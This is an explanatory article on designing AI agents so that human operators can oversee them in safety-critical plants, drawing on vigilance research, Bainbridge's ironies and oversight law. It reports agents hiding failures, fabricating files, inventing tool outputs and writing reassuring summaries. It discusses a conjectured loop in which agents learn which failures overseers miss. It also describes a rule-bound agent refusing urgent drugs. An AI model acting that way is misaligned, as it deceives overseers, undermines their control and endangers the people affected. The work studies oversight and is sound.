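# Human-centred design of agentic AI for safety-critical work

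## Why operators become passive, and what AI agents add to the problem

Human-centred design of agentic AI means building AI agents around the people who are responsible for what the agents do. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little direction along the way. Companies and public services are starting to put such agents into control rooms, cockpits, hospitals and emergency services, where a mistake can injure or kill people. An operator, such as a pilot, plant controller or nurse, is still responsible for the process while it runs. The central difficulty is an old one in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. When a machine works well, its operator has little to do, and after months of this the operator is badly prepared to deal with a failure.

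In an invented example, an AI agent adjusts the feed and cooling of a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat, and one operator supervises it from a control room. For months the agent runs the reactor well. Then deposits build up on a temperature sensor, which reads a little lower every hour. The agent treats the reading as true and reduces the cooling water to bring the reading back up. This keeps the displayed temperature on target while the reactor gets hotter. Another screen shows the pressure slowly rising, but the agent's running summary describes the process as stable.

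The operator has the authority to stop this, and the evidence for doing so is on the pressure screen. But the screen has shown nothing unusual since the spring, so the operator has stopped looking at it. The operator also doesn't know how much cooling water the agent has been using this week, and so wouldn't recognise an abnormal value. And the operator hasn't cooled this reactor from a high temperature by hand for so long that the skill has gone. These three problems need separate remedies. A louder alarm helps an operator who isn't looking, but does little for one who doesn't know what the agent has been doing, and a clear explanation won't restore a lost skill.

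### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Engineers call the operator's job in such a plant supervisory control. The machine makes the moment-to-moment adjustments; the person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. People had trouble keeping watch well before computers ran reactors. In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on. They had thorough training and strong reasons to care, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 review chapter from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

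Mackworth built a task in which a six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step every second. Twelve times in twenty minutes the pointer skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* recounts that some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. Detection fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed down. A break after that first half-hour fully restored performance. A telephone call telling participants to try harder also restored it for a while. Warning them that an aircraft on a second display had entered a danger zone, and that they should expect more signals, made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, attributes the call's effect to the interruption rather than the urging.

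Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and it is smaller than its reputation suggests. The National Research Council's chapter puts Mackworth's drop at about 10 percent in the first half-hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. The 2025 review reproduces curves from three laboratories, where people caught between 67 and 85 percent of the signals at the start and between just over 50 and about 75 percent at the end. The signal rate should worry a plant designer more, because people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. Mackworth's pointer skipped 36 times an hour, whereas the invented reactor agent has gone wrong once in months.

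Watching a clock face may not represent control-room work well. The National Research Council's chapter describes experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, in which the decrement shrank or vanished over several hours, although people still missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, the decline began with the first signal.

Psychologists also disagree about why people detect fewer signals as a shift goes on. They usually study the problem with signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average impression made by a signal and the average impression made by anything else. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the observer reports a signal. Late in a shift, an observer may become less sensitive or adopt a stricter criterion.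 They may also stop paying attention for a short time, which reduces both correct reports and false alarms and so can be mistaken for either of the other changes. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent studies consistently find stricter criteria and lapses of attention, but find a loss of sensitivity less consistently. If that is right, some operators notice an unusual pressure reading but don't report it, and a brighter display would not help them much.

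Complacency means checking a machine less than one should because it has seemed reliable. It tends to appear when people have too much to do, whereas Mackworth's watchers had too little. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. People whose only task was to monitor the automated system caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it had been. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An operator who handles phone calls and permits while the agent runs the reactor is in that position.

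Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it gives no prompt, despite other available evidence. Researchers long studied it separately from complacency, though the two are easy to confuse. A complacent operator never opens the pressure screen, whereas an operator with automation bias opens it, sees the rise and still believes the agent's summary. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, describes early autopilot accidents in which some pilots accepted whatever the autopilot did and others failed to act because it had not prompted them.

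### Looking without understanding

An operator can watch every screen and still not know what is going on. That knowledge is called situational awareness, and its standard definition goes back to a 1995 paper by the engineer Mica Endsley. It has three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. In the invented reactor, the operator perceives that pressure is rising while the temperature trace stays flat. Understanding means working out that the two readings can't both be right, that the temperature sensor is reading low, and that the agent is cutting the cooling because of it. Anticipating means seeing that the reaction will soon produce heat faster than the remaining cooling can remove it, and estimating how many minutes are left.

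Each level depends on the one below, and all of them depend on attention. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* gives the example of network-security analysts, who sift long lists of alerts, most of them false. Their understanding of the threats is limited by their ability to keep concentrating on the list.

People who control a process themselves build much of this awareness without trying, because they learn something about its current state from every adjustment they make. Once the machine makes the adjustments, they no longer learn this way. Researchers describe such operators as "out of the loop", meaning that they no longer take part in the process and so are slow or unable to take it over. Communications of the ACM cites China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, when the crew of a Boeing 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine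 failure. The pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument about skill in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, is older than much of this research and still organises most of it. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable wants to remove them, and so automates everything he or she knows how to automate. The operator is left with what Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks", which amount to monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it in an emergency.

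Taking over a process requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. After months of monitoring, an expert can perform like a beginner again and be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy corrections.

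Takeover also needs knowledge, and people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often. Operators acquire this knowledge by acting on the process and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Finally, the operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift began, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. And since takeover comes when something has already gone wrong, it requires unusual actions from an operator who is less practised than normal.

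Bainbridge also doubts that operators can monitor well. She cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody, however motivated, can keep effective watch on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour, which is much stronger than a 10 percent drop supports. Her other points don't depend on that number. Automatic alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Operators who are made to keep a log can copy down figures without taking them in. A control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it can compensate no further.

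The owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account. A person therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concludes that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts, which gave operators practice. Better automation leaves them with less practice, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. A NASA presentation describes a related trade-off, in which a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. Bainbridge also relays a concern that still applies. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, using skills that the next generation would never acquire.

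Bainbridge based the paper's argument on a few studies and on knowledge of real plants, and did not test it as a whole. Some operators seem to have reached the same view on their own. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

### What changes with agents built on language models

The computers Bainbridge had in mind followed rules specified in advance. Many of today's agents run on language models, the technology behind chatbots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why these agents are harder to oversee.

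One reason is that the agent puts together its own sequence of actions, so nobody can list every sequence, or every way it might fail, beforehand. Testing behaviour over many steps also takes far more work than testing single answers. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it is running. The operator's instructions change too. *From Task to Intentionality Automation* describes a user who manages outcomes and constraints instead of individual steps. In the invented plant, the operator gives the agent an output target and a temperature limit, and the agent may meet both in a way that no procedure describes.

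Agents produce long records of what they did, faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. These records include written reasoning, the software tools the agent called, the settings it passed to them, revised plans and messages between components. Bainbridge advised that if an operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Current agents mostly work in ways and at speeds that operators cannot follow.

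Agents' accounts of their own work can also be false. Agents invent tools that don't exist or misstate what a real tool returned. Their written reasoning does not always reflect what drove an action, and some of their reports conceal failures. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. Studies cited by Mitchell and colleagues found that people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The summary that calls the overheating reactor stable is an example. An older controller would have shown a wrong number without adding a reassuring explanation.

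The person who wants a result from an agent is usually also the person who must stop it from doing harm. For example, a reactor operator with a production target to meet is in a poor position to refuse the agent's request to raise the feed. Many agents also ask for permission repeatedly, and users who keep confirming harmless requests stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue.

### Whether overseeing agents wears out the overseer

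Mitchell and colleagues then make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Testing cannot catch everything, so safety depends on a person who supervises the agent as it runs. That person needs attention, situational awareness, critical judgement and a thorough knowledge of the work, and extended use of AI erodes all of these. The more an organisation relies on its agents, the less able its supervisors become to catch the agents' mistakes. They ask developers to take the supervisors' needs as seriously as an agent's capability.

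Decades of experiments have documented the vigilance decrement and automation bias, and researchers have begun to measure loss of skill, for instance among endoscopists who had worked with AI. Evidence about agents is newer and comes largely from programming. Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu found experienced developers treating an agent's stated plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assuming that code was correct because it had passed its automated tests.

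However, the studies of declining ability mostly concern people who let AI do part of their work, such as writing an essay. They do not separate the effect of overseeing AI from the effect of no longer doing the job. The evidence is therefore at least as consistent with disuse as with the slogan's claim that oversight causes the decline. Disuse would be easier for a plant to address, because managers can schedule practice.

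The paper also suggests that careless oversight and agent training can reinforce each other. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how rarely users object. A tired overseer approves quickly and accepts any explanation that reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour the confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified, easily skimmed plans that led to it. These behaviours make the next overseer less careful, and that overseer's approvals go into the next round of training. This can happen without anyone intending it if the developer measures approval instead of whether somebody has properly checked the action.

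People accept machine output too readily, and developers train on human approval. Myra Cheng and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, so training on approval could plausibly reward the wrong qualities. The last step of the loop, in which training on approvals from worn-out overseers makes an agent harder to oversee, is conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that shows this happening, and they call the loop "potential".

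The same goes for their suggestion that agents might learn which failures overseers tend to miss. Dadi Guo and colleagues have shown agents hiding failures, sometimes by fabricating files, but they haven't shown agents exploiting a particular overseer's blind spots, which the paper raises only as a possibility.

The authors observe that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. They mention this as a reason not to rely on human feedback to correct a model, but it also weakens the loop, because tired humans have less influence over what the model learns. In the invented plant, the loop could close only if the supplier retrained the agent on the operator's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues would accept such training only if someone audited the approvals against an independent measure of how well the operator was checking.

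A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while also keeping track of a plan already under way. This difference is the best answer to the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. If that objection is right, the effects are real but modest, and designers should not treat them as permanent.

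Their other answers are weaker. They point to the growing number of people who report losing concentration or ability, and to a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues in which brain recordings showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Self-reports cannot show that an effect will last, and the study tested essay writing rather than oversight. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for anyone to adapt, and cite a finding by Yin and colleagues that efforts to improve models' reasoning make the models more prone to invent or misuse tools.

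Vigilance research partly supports the objectors, though the paper doesn't discuss it. In 1981 Fisk and Schneider had people practise detecting a particular signal for several hundred trials, until detection became automatic, and the decrement disappeared for that signal. So people can adapt, at least to a signal they have practised that thoroughly. An agent's mistakes don't follow such a regular pattern. It may misread a sensor in one month and invent a tool's output in another, and the summary on the operator's screen will be worded just as confidently both times.

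## What a human-centred agentic system has to achieve

Managers who want to avoid the invented reactor's failure have to say what they expect of an agent before they buy it, and "human-centred" is too vague for a contract. The closest thing to an official definition is in *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying findings from human factors research. A system is usable if particular users can reach particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular setting. ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" because a design also affects people who never use it. The standard is still current, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, dates its latest confirmation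 to May 2025.

Its six principles concern how a design team works. The team starts from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments, involves users throughout, and lets their evaluations drive the design. It works in repeated cycles, considers the whole user experience and includes people from several disciplines. An auditor could check most of this from meeting records and test reports. But the principles don't specify what the finished system must do when something goes wrong, and ISO states that the document does not cover safety in detail. The operators of the invented reactor agent had an uneventful spring, so a team could have followed all six principles, built that agent and recorded high user satisfaction.

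### Being in command

Cockpit designers faced that gap decades ago. In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) discusses two airliner accidents, at Detroit and Dallas. Both crews apparently skipped a check of the aircraft's settings before take-off, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them failed. Engineers had installed such warnings as a backup, but after a period of dependable service, pilots had come to rely on them as their primary safeguard.

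Billings assumes that the pilot bears final responsibility for safety and so must be in command. The other principles follow from that one. To command, the pilot needs an active role, either flying the aircraft or managing the machines that fly it, and needs a steady flow of information to stay involved. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, because computers fail in unpredicted ways. Monitoring works only if the automation normally behaves predictably, since people spot a fault by comparing what they see with what they expected. The automation should monitor the pilot too, because pilots make mistakes. Finally, the pilot must know what the automation is meant to be doing, and the automation must have information about what the pilot intends, because an action can't be checked without knowing its purpose.

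The order matters for a designer because a failure low in the chain undoes everything above it. The hypothetical reactor operator was formally in command, but nobody had arranged for the operator to know how much cooling water the agent was using. The operator was therefore not involved and could not exercise that command.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) lists two principles that Billings later added, that a function should be automated only for a good reason and that automation should be simple to learn and operate. Billings also held that automation should never fail silently. Kirwan warns that AI threatens several of Billings's principles, especially predictability and knowledge of intent. A designer can make an agent's limits predictable even if nobody can predict its individual steps, for example by fixing a minimum cooling flow that the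 agent cannot lower.

### Whether high automation and high control can go together

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that people can stay in command of a system that is highly automated. The two seem to conflict because people buy agents to do the work, and most scales of autonomy assume that the machine gains whatever control the person gives up. Shneiderman instead treats human control and automation as separate axes, and argues that designers should aim for a high level of both when tasks are complex and poorly understood. His examples include cameras, lifts and surgical robots that let a surgeon make finer incisions in organs that are hard to reach. The people who use these machines think of themselves as operating them, however much happens automatically.

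The chart also marks two ways to fail, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman's example of over-automation is the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control system, which depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the pilots' manual and did not train pilots to override it. An example of over-control is letting a train driver take a curve at any speed, when automatic limits can prevent the driver from going too fast.

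Shneiderman concedes part of the case against the claim. He accepts high automation with little human control for airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which act too fast for anyone to intervene, provided that developers test them extensively and keep monitoring them in use. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader reacts, which would make the trader's authority meaningless.

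A harder objection is that the person and the machine in these examples control different things. A photographer chooses the picture and the camera sets the focus. For any single decision, such as how far to open the cooling valve in the next minute, the machine either waits for the person or doesn't. High human control and high automation coexist only because the person controls something else, usually a goal or a limit. AI agents also take over many of these higher-level choices, so a designer has to work out what is left for the operator to control.

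The chart also does not show how control changes over time. A newly trained operator may have real control over a highly automated reactor in the first week. If Bainbridge was right that unused skills deteriorate, the same operator will have less control a year later, even if the design has not changed. Shneiderman's framework is still a reasonable aim and helps a buyer ask which decisions the operator controls and how, but a supplier placing a product in the top right corner of the chart does not show that it belongs there.

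### Control that a person can use

Lawyers and philosophers use the phrase "meaningful human control" for control that a person can exercise in practice, as opposed to authority that exists only in a procedure. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, looked for properties that developers could build towards. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, and begin by asking what oversight is for. Their answer is that it reduces risk. A person oversees a system effectively, on their account, if and only if that person meets four conditions:

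- **Causal power:** the person can change the system or its effects enough to matter.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which risks are near and what each possible intervention would do.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it through, which requires being awake, attentive and free to act.
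- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their proper weight.

Philosophers commonly require the first three conditions for holding someone morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, an operator who could not have prevented an accident is also not to blame for it. *Don't blame me* (2026) found a similar pattern in people's perceptions. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had one. This finding is about how people felt, so it can't show that meeting the four conditions prevents crashes.

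Designers have least influence over intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that they can at least make the work motivating, which may make suitable intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions vague in their definition, because a reactor and a university admissions tool need different amounts of each. They also report a more basic criticism, made by Green among others, that there is little evidence that people reliably catch AI systems' errors, and that oversight can legitimise a flawed product. Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught machine errors in some studies. The four conditions can't settle that dispute, but a designer can check before launch whether any real operator could meet them.

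### A stop button and ten seconds

Suppose the reactor operator has a working stop button and ten seconds before the agent's next step, but cannot see the agent's plan. Pressing the button stops the agent but leaves the cooling valve where the agent last set it, so the reactor continues to heat up. Unless the button also cuts the feed and restores the cooling, it gives the operator little causal power over the reactor. It comes close to what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a control that seems to influence the system but makes no relevant difference.

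The person overseeing the reactor has no epistemic access, and the short time is only part of the reason. Sterz and colleagues count it as effective oversight when someone sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. That person can see both the danger and how to stop it. The reactor's overseer has ten seconds with a steady temperature reading and the agent's reassuring summary, and neither gives a reason to intervene.

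An operator's self-control is doubtful after months of uneventful watching. Sterz and colleagues make the same point about overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The operator may also have divided intentions because of the production target.

The operator's epistemic access only has to be sufficient for the task. If stopping were always safe and cheap, the operator could press the stop button whenever in doubt and would need to know very little. But in a chemical plant an unnecessary stop may ruin a batch, and after a few of those the managers would probably ask for fewer stops. The designer can therefore make stopping safe and cheap, or show the agent's plan early enough for the operator to judge it. If neither is possible, an automatic trip has to protect the reactor, and the safety case should not count the operator as a safeguard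 against that hazard.

### What the law and aviation rules require

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues quote the version that the European Parliament corrected in 2024. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

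- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

The button in the ten-second case would fail the last of these, because the reactor would not be in a safe state. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input, and the invented accident began with an input from a fouled temperature sensor. The list mentions automation bias but leaves out exhaustion and motivation. Awareness of this bias may not help much, since Kirwan reports that training doesn't easily cure it and that experienced users show it too.

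None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to start enforcing the first of them in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI that serves as a safety component under EU product law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The reactor agent's supplier would first have to establish whether the agent belongs to either group.

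Aviation has more specific rules. The *Automation* chapter, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, states that "Automated systems shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role". The FAA took this rule from Billings and gives the same reasons, that the user is responsible for the task and that automation fails. In Europe, the certification standard CS-25.1302 requires, in Kirwan's summary, that cockpit controls and displays suit the people who use them in normal operation, degraded modes and emergencies. An agent's display would not meet that kind of requirement if it worked only while the agent was working.

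### Kirwan's questions

Kirwan, who works at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, has turned such principles into a far longer list of 165 requirements by his count (his subtotals add up to 167). They fall into eight areas: human-centred design, roles and responsibilities, sense-making, communication, teamworking, errors and failure management, competencies and training, and organisational readiness. Sense-making, which covers situational awareness and explanations, is the largest area. Each requirement is a question that a design team answers with a yes or no and a justification, or marks as not applicable or still to be decided.

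Some of the questions would be awkward for the reactor agent's supplier. Kirwan asks whether the operator can see the data that the AI ignored, such as outliers, and whether there are "sufficient 'unfiltered' (non-AI) displays of critical functions" for the operator to verify the system's true state independently. Another question is about training: "Has the human seen examples of AI incorrect information/advice in simulation training?" Kirwan also asks whether the operator would have enough information to take control safely if the AI gave it up unexpectedly.

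He tried the list on three prototypes, usually spending a full day with each design team. One prototype directs a startled pilot's attention to the right instruments, one proposes alternative airports, and one sequences landings and take-offs on a single runway. The session on the first prototype raised 27 issues for the team to consider, and all three teams found the exercise useful.

The published answers also show how easily a team can answer yes. All three prototypes passed the question of whether the human is still in charge. Yet the runway assistant applies its new sequence if the controller does nothing for a short time, so a controller who has stopped looking would accept every change. Another question covers whether users trust the AI without over-trusting it, and whether anyone has taught them to recognise its malfunctions. The recorded answer is yes, but according to the justification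 beside it, nobody had taught them.

The trial shows that the questions provoke useful discussion, but not whether systems that satisfy them have fewer accidents. Kirwan calls the set of questions a preliminary step. He wrote it for narrower machine-learning assistants and excluded large language models, so it may miss problems specific to newer agents.

### Blame without control

According to Kirwan, pilots and controllers may have to justify themselves in court whether they follow an AI's advice or reject it. If an accident results, the court may ask why they did not recognise bad advice or why they ignored the advice they were given.

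In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of the nearest human operator when they are blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

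Her main industrial case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also tolerated weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident. Newspapers still blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

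Elish accepts that the operators' actions mattered, but she objects to an account that leaves out the designers, managers and regulators who had decided what the operators could see. By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the operators had causal power but lacked epistemic access. The hypothetical reactor operator is in the same position and has also signed the shift log.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that making operators more accountable may improve their attention, but that operators who have to file a report after every override may stop overriding the system. An organisation should decide before launch who is accountable for each hazard, and check that this person has the means to control it.

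### Requirements for the invented reactor

These requirements apply the principles to the invented plant. The evidence for them has to come from tests with working operators before and after launch.

| Requirement | Evidence that the system meets it |
|---|---|
| The operator can bring the reactor to a safe state from any condition the agent can create. | In simulator trials, operators press stop at the worst possible moments and the reactor cools safely each time. |
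| The operator has time to notice a problem, understand it and act. An automatic trip covers any hazard that develops faster. | Operators' slowest responses still leave a margin before danger. For faster hazards, the trip works while the operator does nothing. |
| The operator can check the reactor without relying on the agent. | Operators identify a drifting temperature sensor from independent displays while the agent's summary calls the process stable. |
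| The operator knows what the agent is doing and what it intends to do next. | Operators' answers in the middle of a shift, for example about cooling-water use, match the agent's log. |
| The agent stays within limits that the operator knows. | With false sensor readings and conflicting targets, the agent still cannot reduce cooling below the fixed minimum. |
| The operator has experience of the agent being wrong. | Training records show which faults each operator met in the simulator and which ones he or she recognised. |
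| The operator can stop the agent on suspicion without being penalised. | Shift records include unnecessary stops, and managers have not counted the lost output against anyone. |
| Nobody answers for a hazard that he or she cannot control. | A document agreed before launch names the responsible person for each hazard, with the controls and information that person has. |

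## Studying the work and dividing it between people and agents

Before a supplier can design for those requirements, somebody must decide which work the operator will do and which the agent will do, a decision human factors specialists call function allocation. *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization* (Kovesdi, 2023) describes a procedure from Roth, Sushereba and Militello. A design team analyses the demands of the work, sketches several ways to divide it, examines how people and machines would depend on each other, and compares the trade-offs. To apply this to an AI agent, the team watches the work, breaks it into tasks, lists which tasks depend on which, proposes divisions, and checks each division for new ways to fail.

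Sometimes designers have no existing work to watch. Ernst, Militello and Roth used a similar six-step method for a planned US Army attack helicopter, and had to begin by describing the world in which its crew would fly. At a chemical plant, designers can watch the operators who already run the reactor.

### Watching the work before changing it

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) distinguishes work-as-done, how people actually do a job, from work-as-imagined, how managers, designers and procedure writers think they do it. The two always differ, because nobody can foresee every condition and people adjust what they do to the conditions they meet.

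Furniss, Nelson and colleagues found such a gap in a 20-bed intensive care unit in the English Midlands (*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, 2020). Clinicians, safety specialists and human factors researchers met about once a month from September 2018 to May 2019 and mapped how the unit gives drugs through a drip. They used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which breaks a system into activities and traces how variation in one affects the others. Their map has 38 activities.

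Nurses on this unit sometimes gave a drug before it had been prescribed in writing, although ideally the prescription comes first. In an emergency, a doctor would give a spoken order and write it up afterwards. At other times, an infusion was about to run out and no doctor was free to renew it, so the nurse continued it, expecting an order. The nurses had their own safeguards. Two nurses were supposed to hear any spoken order for a high-risk drug, and they recorded the dose in their notes and then had to make sure that the prescription followed.

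An agent built from the written rules and given control of the pumps would have refused to start an urgent drug until a doctor had typed the prescription, and it would have let an infusion lapse while the doctor was with another patient. Furniss and colleagues warn that blocking unprescribed drugs "could be disastrous in urgent cases". The rules also conflict. One policy requires a nurse to have a colleague double-check an infusion, but another requires that colleague to stay with his or her own patient. Nurses settle the conflict by judging how risky the drug is, whereas an agent that enforced both policies would leave the patient waiting.

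Furniss describes a better design in Human Reliability Associates' *AI Agents and Human Performance*. The nurse would record that the drug had no prescription, and the system would immediately alert a doctor to review it. The nurses replied that this could never go into the system, because managers who learned of the practice would "double down and exclude it". A team that talks only to managers will therefore hear the written rules again. Staff will describe the real work only if doing so can't get them into trouble.

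The study covers one unit, the clinicians who described the work belonged to the research team, and the team deliberately left errors out of its analysis. The study explains why nurses depart from the rules but can't show how often this harms patients. Hollnagel and Dekker say there is ample evidence that departing from the rules can be safer in unusual situations, so designers have good reason to find out about a workaround before introducing automation that removes it. But some workarounds are dangerous, and designers have to judge each one.

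Few developers study the wider work around the machine. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects on AI and autonomous machines, in fields from shipping to fruit picking. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, had used a method for studying that wider work.

### Listing the tasks and what connects them

In the invented plant, the written procedure for cooling is a single line telling operators to keep the reactor at its target temperature by adjusting the cooling water. Observers who sit with the operators for a few weeks see an experienced operator open the valve slightly, wait to see whether the temperature responds as it usually does, and glance at the pressure. If the two readings are inconsistent, the operator radios a field technician to read the gauge on the vessel itself. A developer who had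 only the procedure would build an agent that adjusts the cooling to match one temperature reading, which is how the invented accident began.

Watching operators misses much of their skill, which lies in judgements that leave no visible trace. Kovesdi recommends interviews that draw out how operators think, a technique called cognitive task analysis. Kovesdi also recommends a table with situations as rows and functions as columns. For the reactor, the rows might be normal running, start-up, cleaning, a faulty sensor and a loss of cooling water. Filling in the table exposes tasks that only come up twice a year, which a few weeks of observation would miss.

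The team then has to record what each task depends on. When operators suspect the temperature sensor, it is often because they have just moved the valve and the reading didn't respond properly. Checking the sensor therefore depends on adjusting the valve, though the two look like separate items on a task list.

### From the Fitts list to joint work

Once the tasks are listed, the obvious next step is to ask whether people or machines do each one better. The psychologist Paul Fitts made this into a method in a 1951 report on air traffic control. On his list, people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast, applying force precisely, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. Engineers call such lists MABA-MABA,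 for "men are better at, machines are better at".

Much of the human column is out of date. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review of 123 sources for the nuclear industry, notes that machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. Few of the sources mention Fitts by name, but nearly all the sources that discuss keeping people involved still reserve decisions for people and give machines the routine work.

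Many designers automate whatever they can, without making any comparison, and leave the operator the rest. Bainbridge criticised this habit. In the reactor's control room, the operator would be left with phone calls, permits, watching the agent and handling emergencies, which nobody would choose to combine into one job.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to the comparison itself because it depends on a machine being able to replace a person in one task without changing the rest of the job. In their view, automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so the more pressing question is how to make people and machines "get along together". For example, a Fitts list for the reactor would give the valve to the agent and leave the sensor check with the operator, who would then no longer see the responses that used to prompt the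 check.

They are right about this, but a designer still has to decide who moves the valve. *Requirements for effective function allocation* suggests a way to decide that takes the objection into account. Dividing up the tasks creates new coordination tasks, and each party must be able to handle all its tasks together, including the new ones. The designer can therefore list the coordination tasks and allocate them too. Other people's work may also change. *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* notes that most methods compare the abilities of individual people and machines. In the invented plant, the field technician used to learn of trouble from the operator's radio calls, and those calls may stop.

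The table sets out one possible division for the invented reactor. The last three rows are work that didn't exist before.

| Before the agent | After the agent | What could newly go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reads temperature and pressure. | Agent reads both continuously, and the operator checks them now and then. | The operator stops checking. |
| Operator adjusts the cooling valve and watches the response. | Agent adjusts the valve and writes a summary. | The operator no longer learns how the reactor responds. |
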